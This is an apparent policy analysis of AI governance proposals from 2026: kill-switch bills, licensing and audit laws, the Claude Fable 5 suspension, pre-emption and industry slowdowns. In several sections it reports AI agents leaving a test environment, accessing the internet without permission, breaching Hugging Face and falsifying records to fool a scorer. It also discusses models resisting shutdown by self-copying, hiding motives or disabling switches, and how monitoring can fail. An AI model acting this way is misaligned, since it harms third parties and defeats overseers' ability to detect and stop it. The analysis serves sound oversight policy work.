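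The research group Rethink Priorities compared its result in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023) with earlier polls that had found 58–61% support for a pause, and thought its more neutral wording might explain part of the difference. Gallup's result, from a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, is the highest of the three, but it concerns safety rules in general, so someone could choose that answer and still oppose stopping any training run.

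The 64% in the Future of Life Institute's poll combines people who would allow superhuman AI once it is proven safe with those who would never allow it, so it doesn't show majority support for a permanent ban. Because the institute also campaigns for a prohibition, the poll's wording needs careful reading. Pollsters could test support for the bill more fairly by describing the pause, the benefits it might delay and the risk that other countries would continue developing advanced AI, then asking people to choose. All three polls predate the Hugging Face breach, which may have increased support.

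Other signs of public unease are weak evidence of how people view superintelligence. An AP-NORC poll in 2026 found that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that, of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in November, voters passed about 33 that were restrictive. They worried mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. A company could satisfy many of these voters by building its data centre elsewhere, and still train the same model.

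### The new Congress

The bill's prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both houses, but it is still very unlikely to become law soon. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the sponsors had asked Democrats to make the bill a top priority if they won. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original House sponsors, said a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence should lead the agenda from "day 1".

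Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November. If neither passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, both will lapse, and Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce them. Democratic committee chairs could then hold hearings and call AI executives to testify, which would give the proposal more attention than it got under Republicans. But most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and many Democrats prefer narrower measures.

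President Trump could also veto the bill, and two-thirds of each house would have to vote to override him. In September he told the United Nations, speaking of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," though he had just ordered his administration to use "super intelligence" as its new name for AI in general. His executive order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing before companies release new models, which the bill would effectively require. Unless he changes his mind, the ban and the pause have almost no chance of becoming law before his term ends in January 2029.

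WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two narrower bills, each with a Republican and a Democrat among its lead sponsors. One would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems, and the other would require audits. Neither would ban superintelligence, but both could give the government some experience of checking or stopping AI systems before it has to decide whether to impose a general pause.

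## Emergency shutdown powers

The narrower bill on shutdown, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would require American companies to keep a way of switching their models off and let the federal government order a shutdown. BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) points out that companies currently have no such legal duty. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. ControlAI supports the bill.

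### What the House bill requires

The details below come from a drafting copy, dated 13 July, of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The draft covers an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. The draft exempts academic and other non-commercial uses.

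The revenue test may leave out the newest models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so Astra earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" means each model separately, the bill couldn't apply to Astra before 2027, and a company that replaced its flagship every year might always have one model the law didn't cover. This gap wouldn't exist if the phrase means all of a company's large models together. The Homeland Security Department could settle which meaning applies, because the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after.

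The department would also have 90 days to write rules on shutdown. A company would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off some or all of its users, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. The draft lists four kinds:

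- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down, or interference with one;
- a system hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism;
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Once the department finds that an incident has occurred, it can order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. It must first consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must preserve the model's weights and records so that investigators can still study them. It has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. It can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. ControlAI's British draft gives no right of appeal against its emergency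 directions.

The department can't issue an order merely because it expects an incident. But some incidents on the list could be very minor. Read literally, the list would give the department grounds to act if a coding agent hid one deleted file from its monitor.

Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. The larger fine would total $7.3 billion over a year, which a company with a very profitable model might be able to pay. But the Attorney General could also seek a court order, which few executives would defy.

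### Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach?

The government probably could not have used emergency shutdown powers against most of the attacking agents, because they ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had not offered to anyone or made money from. It would have had a better case against the rest, which ran on the public GPT-5.6 Sol.

A bigger difficulty is that the breach began during a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses. The draft defines it as testing "in a controlled environment", so a government lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents left the test environment. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing",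 and OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on their assigned test.

Some exemption from reporting makes sense because testers provoke dangerous behaviour deliberately, and a company that had to report every instance would have a reason to test less. Congress could exempt behaviour that stays inside the test environment and require a report whenever a system reaches anything outside it, whether or not the company has released the model.

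With that change, the bill might have prevented the breach, but only if OpenAI had reported the early warnings. Around 26 May, staff noticed agents using the internet without permission, so a report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the attack. If OpenAI had treated the 27 June alert as the first incident, its deadline would have been 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. A 15-day reporting deadline is too long for an incident that may still be going on.

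A shutdown order would not have helped during the attack. OpenAI could already stop its agents, but it didn't know what they were doing until a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.

### The Senate bill and the British amendment

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but companies would decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks,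 which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

Paul's objection is much weaker against the House bill, because few medical tools would earn $500 million a year. Leaving the decision to companies would prevent a president from using the switch against a company he disliked. But a company that would lose money by shutting down its main product has a reason to wait.

ControlAI helped Alex Sobel write an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that targets data centres rather than AI models. ControlAI says the amendment would let a minister order data centres in Britain to shut down, as a last resort, during AI security and operational emergencies.

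| Proposal | Who decides | What shuts down | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | Homeland Security Department, after an incident | A large company's AI system, wholly or partly | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act, US Senate | The company | An advanced model sold in the US | Fast-track attempt failed on 16 September |
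| Amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | A government minister | Data centres in Britain | Government rejected such powers in September; no recorded vote |

Closing a data centre is a drastic way to stop one AI system, because the same building may also handle a bank's payments or a hospital's records. It also wouldn't stop a model that British customers use on American servers. But the power works without the developer's help, which matters for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them and the developer can't withdraw them once they are public. An article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu quotes him calling this "a difficult problem" and reports that his bill doesn't currently cover those models.

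The House bill has the best prospects of the three. On 18 November, House Democrats elected Lieu as their caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. He wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January, but that is unlikely in so short a time. In September, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted Senator Mark Warner on his colleagues: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." If the bill lapses, Lieu can reintroduce it in the next House, which his party will control and where he will have a say over the agenda.

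### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government has already taken a frontier model offline without any of these laws. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) reports that Anthropic complied within hours. The company disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it had no quick way to check everyone's nationality. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

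Anthropic said the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that stop people from using Fable 5 for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. The company considered the problem minor and common to other models, and said it had received no detailed written explanation.

The government never published the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under this law, the Commerce Department can write privately to a company to say that it needs an export licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about chips bound for China, but never one this broad. Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out the government's case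 that export controls have always reached software and exist to cover civilian technology with military uses, such as a frontier model. That is plausible in general, but a power concerned with weapons of mass destruction seems a poor fit for a jailbreak that finds software flaws. Still, nobody can judge the order properly without seeing it.

The suspension lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department ended it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

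The case shows that a government can very quickly cut off public access to a model that runs on the developer's machines if the developer obeys. It does not show whether a government could shut down a system that resists, because Fable 5 was not trying to stay online. Fable 5 was also easy to give up because it was one of Anthropic's newest models. Few customers could have come to depend on it, and they could switch to an older one.

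The secrecy did some harm. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and some people suspected that the June order was another attack on the company. The order may have had a good security reason, but the government gave the public no way to tell. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law (quoted in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

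Lieu cites the episode as proof that his bill is necessary. He argues that Washington had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument" that offered nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. He is right that the instrument was blunt, but his bill probably wouldn't have authorised the suspension either, because officials were worried about what people might do with a jailbreak and the bill applies only after an incident has happened. If Congress wants a lawful way to handle such cases, it needs to add a power, preferably with a short time limit, to act on a serious and well-documented risk.

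### Would shutdown work against a system that resists?

A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, even without a survival instinct, because being switched off will usually prevent it from succeeding. The news site Semafor says a capable model might resist by copying itself across the internet, hiding its motives or disabling the switch, and that models have already been caught trying all three. There is no evidence that the agents in the July breach tried to prevent anyone from stopping them. However, the material they left behind helped later agents regain control of OpenAI's package store, so ending a run doesn't necessarily end its effects.

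Shutting down a model may not stop it if it has already copied itself elsewhere. The campaign group PauseAI UK (2026) told Parliament that in AISI's evaluations, success at self-replication rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. Copying itself out of a well-guarded company would be harder for a model than succeeding in these tests, but the time available to stop it could be short. A model whose weights take up one terabyte could be copied in full in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff took about five and a half hours to begin shutting down their agents after an alert. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, the same copy would take more than nine days. Such a limit may do more good than a faster shutdown switch, although a system that had taken over the network could remove it.

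The podcast host Prakash Narayanan puts the chance of AI killing everyone by 2050 at zero. In *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, he told Shapira that somebody has to pay for every data centre, which prevents any one AI from taking control of the future. This is a better reason to doubt that an AI could grow rapidly than to doubt that it could survive. A one-terabyte model would barely fit on a single server with eight leading chips of 2024, and an agent able to break into Hugging Face might gain unauthorised use of such a server. It would be much harder to use the thousands of chips needed to train a successor without anyone noticing the cost.

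A shutdown switch helps only if someone detects the problem in time and decides to use it. According to thezvi, Christiano doubts that the companies' risk assessment and governance are mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong. OpenAI's record in July supports his doubt, and Astra's greater control over its written reasoning will make detection harder. Better monitoring would partly help, though it may work less well on agents that write less openly than the July agents did.

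Dependence on AI systems could make them harder to shut down. In his second Hinton lecture, Christiano said that by 2030 there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything. According to BetaKit, he also warned that anyone who stopped using such systems while rivals kept theirs would run risks too. The same problem could arise much sooner on a smaller scale. PauseAI UK points out that a hospital or power company without a backup may keep a compromised system running rather than lose the service. The group wants British law to require both a means of shutdown and a backup. The House bill only tells the department to consider backups, which is the bill's easiest weakness to fix.

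**Reluctance and confusion.** Christiano also argued that a system resisting control could set people with conflicting goals against each other. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes his example of a government that takes dramatic action to shut AI down. The public might not know whether AI had caused the emergency or the government was abusing its power. That seems realistic, since people doubted the government's motives over Fable 5 even though no AI was trying to mislead them. Officials might also hesitate if a foreign rival already had the same technology, which Christiano calls one of the most likely routes to an extremely bad outcome.

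Preparation would help with some of these problems. An official who can slow a model or disable one ability will probably act sooner than one who can only shut it down completely. Published criteria would make an order easier to believe, and regular drills would show whether the switch works and which services fail when the model is shut down. Miotti suggested such drills in 2023, but the House bill doesn't require any, so a company's first full shutdown might come during an emergency.

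None of these measures would give much confidence of stopping a superintelligence, which might hide its intentions until shutdown could no longer stop it. Christiano said in his third lecture that it may already be true that "our brakes are not good enough", which is partly why he wants developers to slow down now. If AI improves gradually, governments will have time to practise shutdowns on weaker systems, which is a reason to pass a shutdown law soon, while systems are still weak enough to practise on safely.

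## Licensing, audits and disclosure laws

If developers needed a licence to train or release a frontier model, governments could act earlier than a shutdown allows. No EU or American law requires such a licence. The laws now in force mostly require companies to write and publish safety plans and to report serious incidents. Illinois will also require outside audits from 2028. Two bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a dangerous model, and a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require companies to join a government testing programme before releasing a model.

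### What each law requires

The state disclosure laws and the FRONTIER Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Can anyone forbid training or release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act; enforcement powers since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it, report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
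| California SB 53; since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report incidents within 15 days | State emergency office and attorney general | $1 million per violation | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405; signed September 2026 | Organisations that audit AI | Meet state standards and register | State agencies | None for a developer without an audit | No |
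| New York RAISE Act; from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, but report incidents within 72 hours and register | New office in the state's financial regulator; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| Illinois SB 315; from January 2027, audits from 2028 | Much the same as SB 53 | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly outside audit | Private auditor, state emergency agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
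| FRONTIER Act; pending | Frontier developers, in three tiers by revenue and AI spending | Framework, yearly audit, 72-hour incident reports; continuing outside assessment for the largest | Private auditors, licensed verifiers and Commerce Department | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | The Commerce Secretary could suspend either in an emergency |

The European Commission has the broadest powers that any authority can already use. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. But the AI Act exempts research on models not yet on the market, so it probably wouldn't have covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

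The state penalties are small. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company earning over $500 million, while the EU's maximum for the same company would be at least €15 million. Publicity may do more than the fines to make a company comply. Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* explains that a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe any testing by outsiders before it releases a new model. Journalists and rival researchers can then compare these claims with what the model does.

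### What an audit would check

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under a late version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor would check whether the company had complied with the Act, including its requirement to follow the company's own safety framework. A company that promised to test a model's hacking ability once before release, and did so, could pass on that point even if one test was plainly inadequate.

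The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the company chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. The same version of the bill gives state officials access only to a redacted report. They could face the same difficulty as readers of METR's October study of Anthropic, from which most of the best evidence had been removed.

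California has started by regulating the auditors. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set up a system for designating expert "independent verification organizations" (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. Neither law appears to require developers to hire an auditor. An early version of SB 813 would have encouraged them to do so by having courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but the legislature dropped this provision. Its removal makes audits less attractive to companies, but also prevents a careless verifier's certification from protecting a careless developer in court.

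### Would a company have to report another July breach?

California and Illinois require a report on loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. California's law, SB 53, was already in force at the time of the July breach, but nobody was hurt, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it to the state on that ground. Both states also require a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of the July agents falsified records, but OpenAI could have argued that trying to fool a test's scorer didn't meet that standard.

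The FRONTIER Act drops the requirement of injury and gives a company 72 hours to report an incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred. If OpenAI had treated the alert of 27 June as a loss of control, its report would have been due on 30 June, eight days before agents began to get out of the rebuilt test environment. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company could claim that agents scanning its internal network were still under control because staff could end the run.

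### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

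The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put the heaviest duties on "very large" developers, which have earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI in the past three years. Each would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate, including those for models the company uses only internally. This is clearly better than an audit that mainly checks whether a company keeps its own promises.

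The bill sets a much weaker standard for adequate safeguards, requiring only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a verifier puts a model's benefits at $200 billion and the chance of a $2 trillion disaster at 5%. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. Few people would accept a chemical plant next door on those terms, particularly if the profits went to someone else. The calculation is even less useful for a superintelligence, because nobody can estimate the benefits or the risk with any confidence.

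A verifier can recommend changes but can't block a release. The company must explain how it will respond, and the verifier must give an opinion on whether that response is enough. The bill itself doesn't require the company to follow the recommendations, but it does require the department to write rules on when corrections become mandatory. If the verifier finds an "imminent catastrophic risk", it has up to 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

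The Secretary could then suspend all or part of the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last up to 90 days and be renewed after a new finding. A company could get a hearing at the department, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. But it generally couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until a final one replaced it. Wilfully defying an order could mean ten years in prison.

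This power is much better suited to the July breach than the AI Kill Switch Act, because it covers unreleased models and doesn't require an incident to have happened. It may also be broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of a disaster on a specified scale, and an imminent one as "present or impending". On a literal reading, the risk must exist now but the disaster could be years away. A determined Secretary could therefore use the power to hold back a model before release, as a licensing authority would, although the Secretary would have to prove the danger.

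The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent the government from citing such a risk to issue another secret order like the one against Claude Fable 5, but it could still rely on export controls if it gave a different reason.

Large developers would have to register before developing, releasing or operating a frontier model. The requirement resembles a licence, but a company would meet it by paying a fee and stating who owns it and whom to contact. Failing to register would cost $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is very little for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

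### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

S. 2938 comes closer to requiring prior approval than any other bill in Congress except the Sanders and Casar bill, under which a new department would have to authorise advanced models after the bill's pause. Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938 on 29 September 2025. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee that day as the latest action. The bill too will lapse in January.

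The U.S. Senate bill *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give the Energy Department 90 days to create a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release such a model without meeting these duties, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Government testers would try to provoke dangerous behaviour at least as hard as real attackers would, then give the developer a formal report.

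But the bill sets no standard that a model must meet before release. If the report showed that a model readily hid its abilities and attacked other companies, the developer could still release it without breaking this law. The department would have some informal power to delay a release, because a company couldn't lawfully go ahead until it had supplied the requested material. The ban on release wouldn't stop a company from using the model internally, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company.

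The department would have to recommend a permanent system within 360 days, including any licensing rules that the test results supported. It would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), an independent blog, calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that would certainly become an active one. That seems likely if the tests find serious problems, but much less likely if they don't. The blog also notes that the bill provides no new money, which is a serious weakness because the programme would need some of the best-paid engineers in the world.

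### One model from training to release

Suppose an American company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations in Texas in 2028, uses it internally for two months, then sells it in the United States and Europe. The table shows where a public authority could stop the company, first under laws already passed and then under each bill.

| Stage | Laws already passed | Added by the FRONTIER Act | Added by S. 2938 |
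|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No stop on safety grounds | **Possible stop:** Commerce Secretary's emergency order | Company must join the testing programme, but no stop |
| Internal use | **Possible partial stop:** export controls might bar foreign staff | **Possible stop:** emergency order | No stop |
| Release in the US | **Possible partial stop:** export controls might bar foreign users | **Possible stop:** emergency order | **Possible stop:** no release until the company meets the programme's demands |
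| Sale in Europe | **Possible stop:** European Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | Possible effect in Europe if an emergency order halts the company's sales | Possible delay if the company is not in compliance |

Under the laws already passed, no authority has a clear power to stop the company's American staff from using the model to build its successor. The company would have to cover the risks of internal use in its framework and send state officials periodic summaries of its assessments. If a summary alarmed them, the officials could ask questions, warn others or seek a fine for broken rules, but no state law lets them halt the work.

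The FRONTIER Act would fill this gap only if the Commerce Department found out in time. A six-monthly assessment could easily miss the two months of internal use. The verifier would have to issue an extra report within seven days of deciding that new abilities had invalidated its last assessment, and the department could order a further assessment at any time, but both measures depend on someone noticing the abilities first. A licence for internal use would instead require the company to apply before it gave the model's agents access to its research systems.

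### The case for a licence

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that governments consider licences for developing or releasing frontier models, alongside safety standards and reporting duties. They were mainly concerned that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and spread quickly once a model is public.

Lawsuits can't prevent this because they usually come after the harm. Two bills before Congress, one by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy and one by Trahan, would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. They might well have helped Hugging Face recover its costs, and the threat of damages gives companies a reason to be careful. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so one worth $1 trillion has no more financial reason to avoid a $10 trillion disaster than a $1 trillion one.

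Licensing also changes who has to provide the evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to show that a model was dangerous, although the company knows far more about it. With licensing, the company would have to show that it had met the conditions for a licence, and missing evidence would count against it.

Supporters of licensing often compare AI with medicines. In 1960 the American maker of the sedative thalidomide applied to sell it, which the law would have allowed after 60 days if the Food and Drug Administration raised no objection. Frances Kelsey, the official reviewing the drug, kept asking for better evidence until doctors abroad discovered that it caused severe birth defects. Thousands of children were born with these defects in other countries, but very few in the United States. Because the regulator could delay approval when the evidence was poor, it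 was able to keep the drug off the market without knowing what was wrong with it.

### Objections and replies

Drug regulators can ask for clinical trials, but AI has no agreed safety test. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour changed greatly when AISI altered its instructions, and models increasingly detect signs that they may be in a test. A regulator could approve a dangerous model after clean results, and customers might then trust it too much.

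This is a good objection to a licence that certifies a model as safe. A licence could instead set conditions that inspectors can check, such as secure weights, live monitoring of internal agents and staff who can stop a run at any hour. These wouldn't make a superintelligence safe, but they address several failures that led to the July breach. A licence that required proof of control over a superintelligence would amount to a ban for now, as it would under ControlAI's 2023 proposal.

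Licences can also protect established companies. If an application costs $20 million in tests and lawyers, it adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion project but 20% to that of a $100 million one. When OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, critics suspected that he wanted to keep out competitors. The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid the problem by exempting smaller spenders from its heaviest duties. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin says it focuses on a "handful of companies". But an efficient newcomer could spend little enough to qualify for the exemption and still build an equally dangerous model. Government-funded testing would reduce the burden on small applicants while still checking whether their models are dangerous.

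The conflict is sharper for open-weight models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that restricting access to powerful models would concentrate power and deprive defenders of useful tools. Hugging Face staff used an open model to investigate the July breach after commercial ones refused to help. But nobody can recall published weights, so regulators can do little about them after release. A sensible rule would be strict about the few open models with the most dangerous abilities and leave the rest alone. It still couldn't stop Americans from downloading a foreign model that their government would have refused to approve.

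Regulators are often slow. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took almost four years, from March 2008 to February 2012, to grant a licence to build and run two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about six months. Congress could set a deadline of, say, 60 days, but would have to decide what happens if the agency misses it. Automatic approval will let dangerous models through when the agency is overworked, while automatic refusal will hold up harmless ones. The better choice depends on the model, so the law could require explicit approval for a large increase in ability and only notice of a minor update.

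Better algorithms will also make any threshold based on computing power out of date, including those in ControlAI's plan. The FRONTIER Act makes this worse by letting officials raise the threshold but not lower it. S. 2938 lets the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but both houses of Congress would have to approve it. The EU has a better solution, because the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its abilities are comparable to those of models above that threshold.

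Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that licensing would become impossible to enforce as training got cheaper. They may eventually be right, but training at the frontier still needs so many chips that a regulator could easily find the main developers. On balance, a licence is justified for the largest developers' most capable models, including for internal use, if its conditions are specific and its deadlines short. The case for licensing ordinary models is much weaker, because courts and existing regulators can usually deal with the harm these models cause.

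### The dispute over pre-emption

The FRONTIER Act would create federal rules on frontier AI and replace the main state ones. In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call reports that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over pre-emption. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports, but states could still regulate how people use AI and protect children.

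The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause is aimed at. The wording leaves it unclear whether the clause covers them. It forbids states to enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that its duties, in force since January 2026, aren't new. The clause would more clearly prevent a state from creating its own licensing requirement to control catastrophic risks, since it covers any approval required for training or release.

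The July text would also leave a gap between state and federal protections. Pre-emption would begin when the bill became law, but the department would have 180 days to set up incident reporting, and companies would have at least a year before their first federal framework and audit were due. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, Californians could lose several protections at once and wait until March 2028 for some of the replacements. Delaying pre-emption until each federal duty took effect would close the gap.

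Companies reasonably want to avoid fifty different sets of rules, but that concern is weak for these three laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as largely harmonised and argues that they already form a national standard in practice. Illinois also plans to accept compliance with a federal law that is at least equivalent to its own. Uniformity would be more valuable if states began to set conflicting technical requirements, such as different tests for the same ability.

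By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she also wanted more incident reporting, and disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and she was prepared to go ahead without him. Her version would let states keep experimenting, but it could cause lawsuits over which law is stricter. For example, Illinois allows a $3 million fine for a repeated violation, while the federal bill allows $1 million for each day.

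AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers still hadn't agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats in the new Congress, so Trahan could probably pass her version there without Republican votes. In the Senate they will have 56 seats and need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could still veto the bill. Uniform rules are the main thing Democrats can offer for those votes. If they give up the states' power to set stricter rules, they will need strong federal requirements, because the states could no longer make up for a weak federal law.

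## Slowdowns led by the companies

Companies chose every slowdown of frontier AI in the United States in 2026 except the 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5. Company leaders also said they wanted to slow down further, together. But most of what they stopped was narrow in scope, and outsiders could check very little of it.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei and staff from OpenAI, Google and Meta (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (6abc, *Employees at the world’s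 biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026).

That headline overstates the request. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it more accurately as a request for the means to slow down if this ever becomes necessary. Someone who wanted AI development to continue at full speed for another two years could have signed the letter. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI endorsed the effort in similar terms, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

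### Amodei's three steps

Earlier in 2026, Amodei argued that a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. By 12 September he had changed his mind about slowing down, but not about stopping. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The July breach had also convinced him that a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

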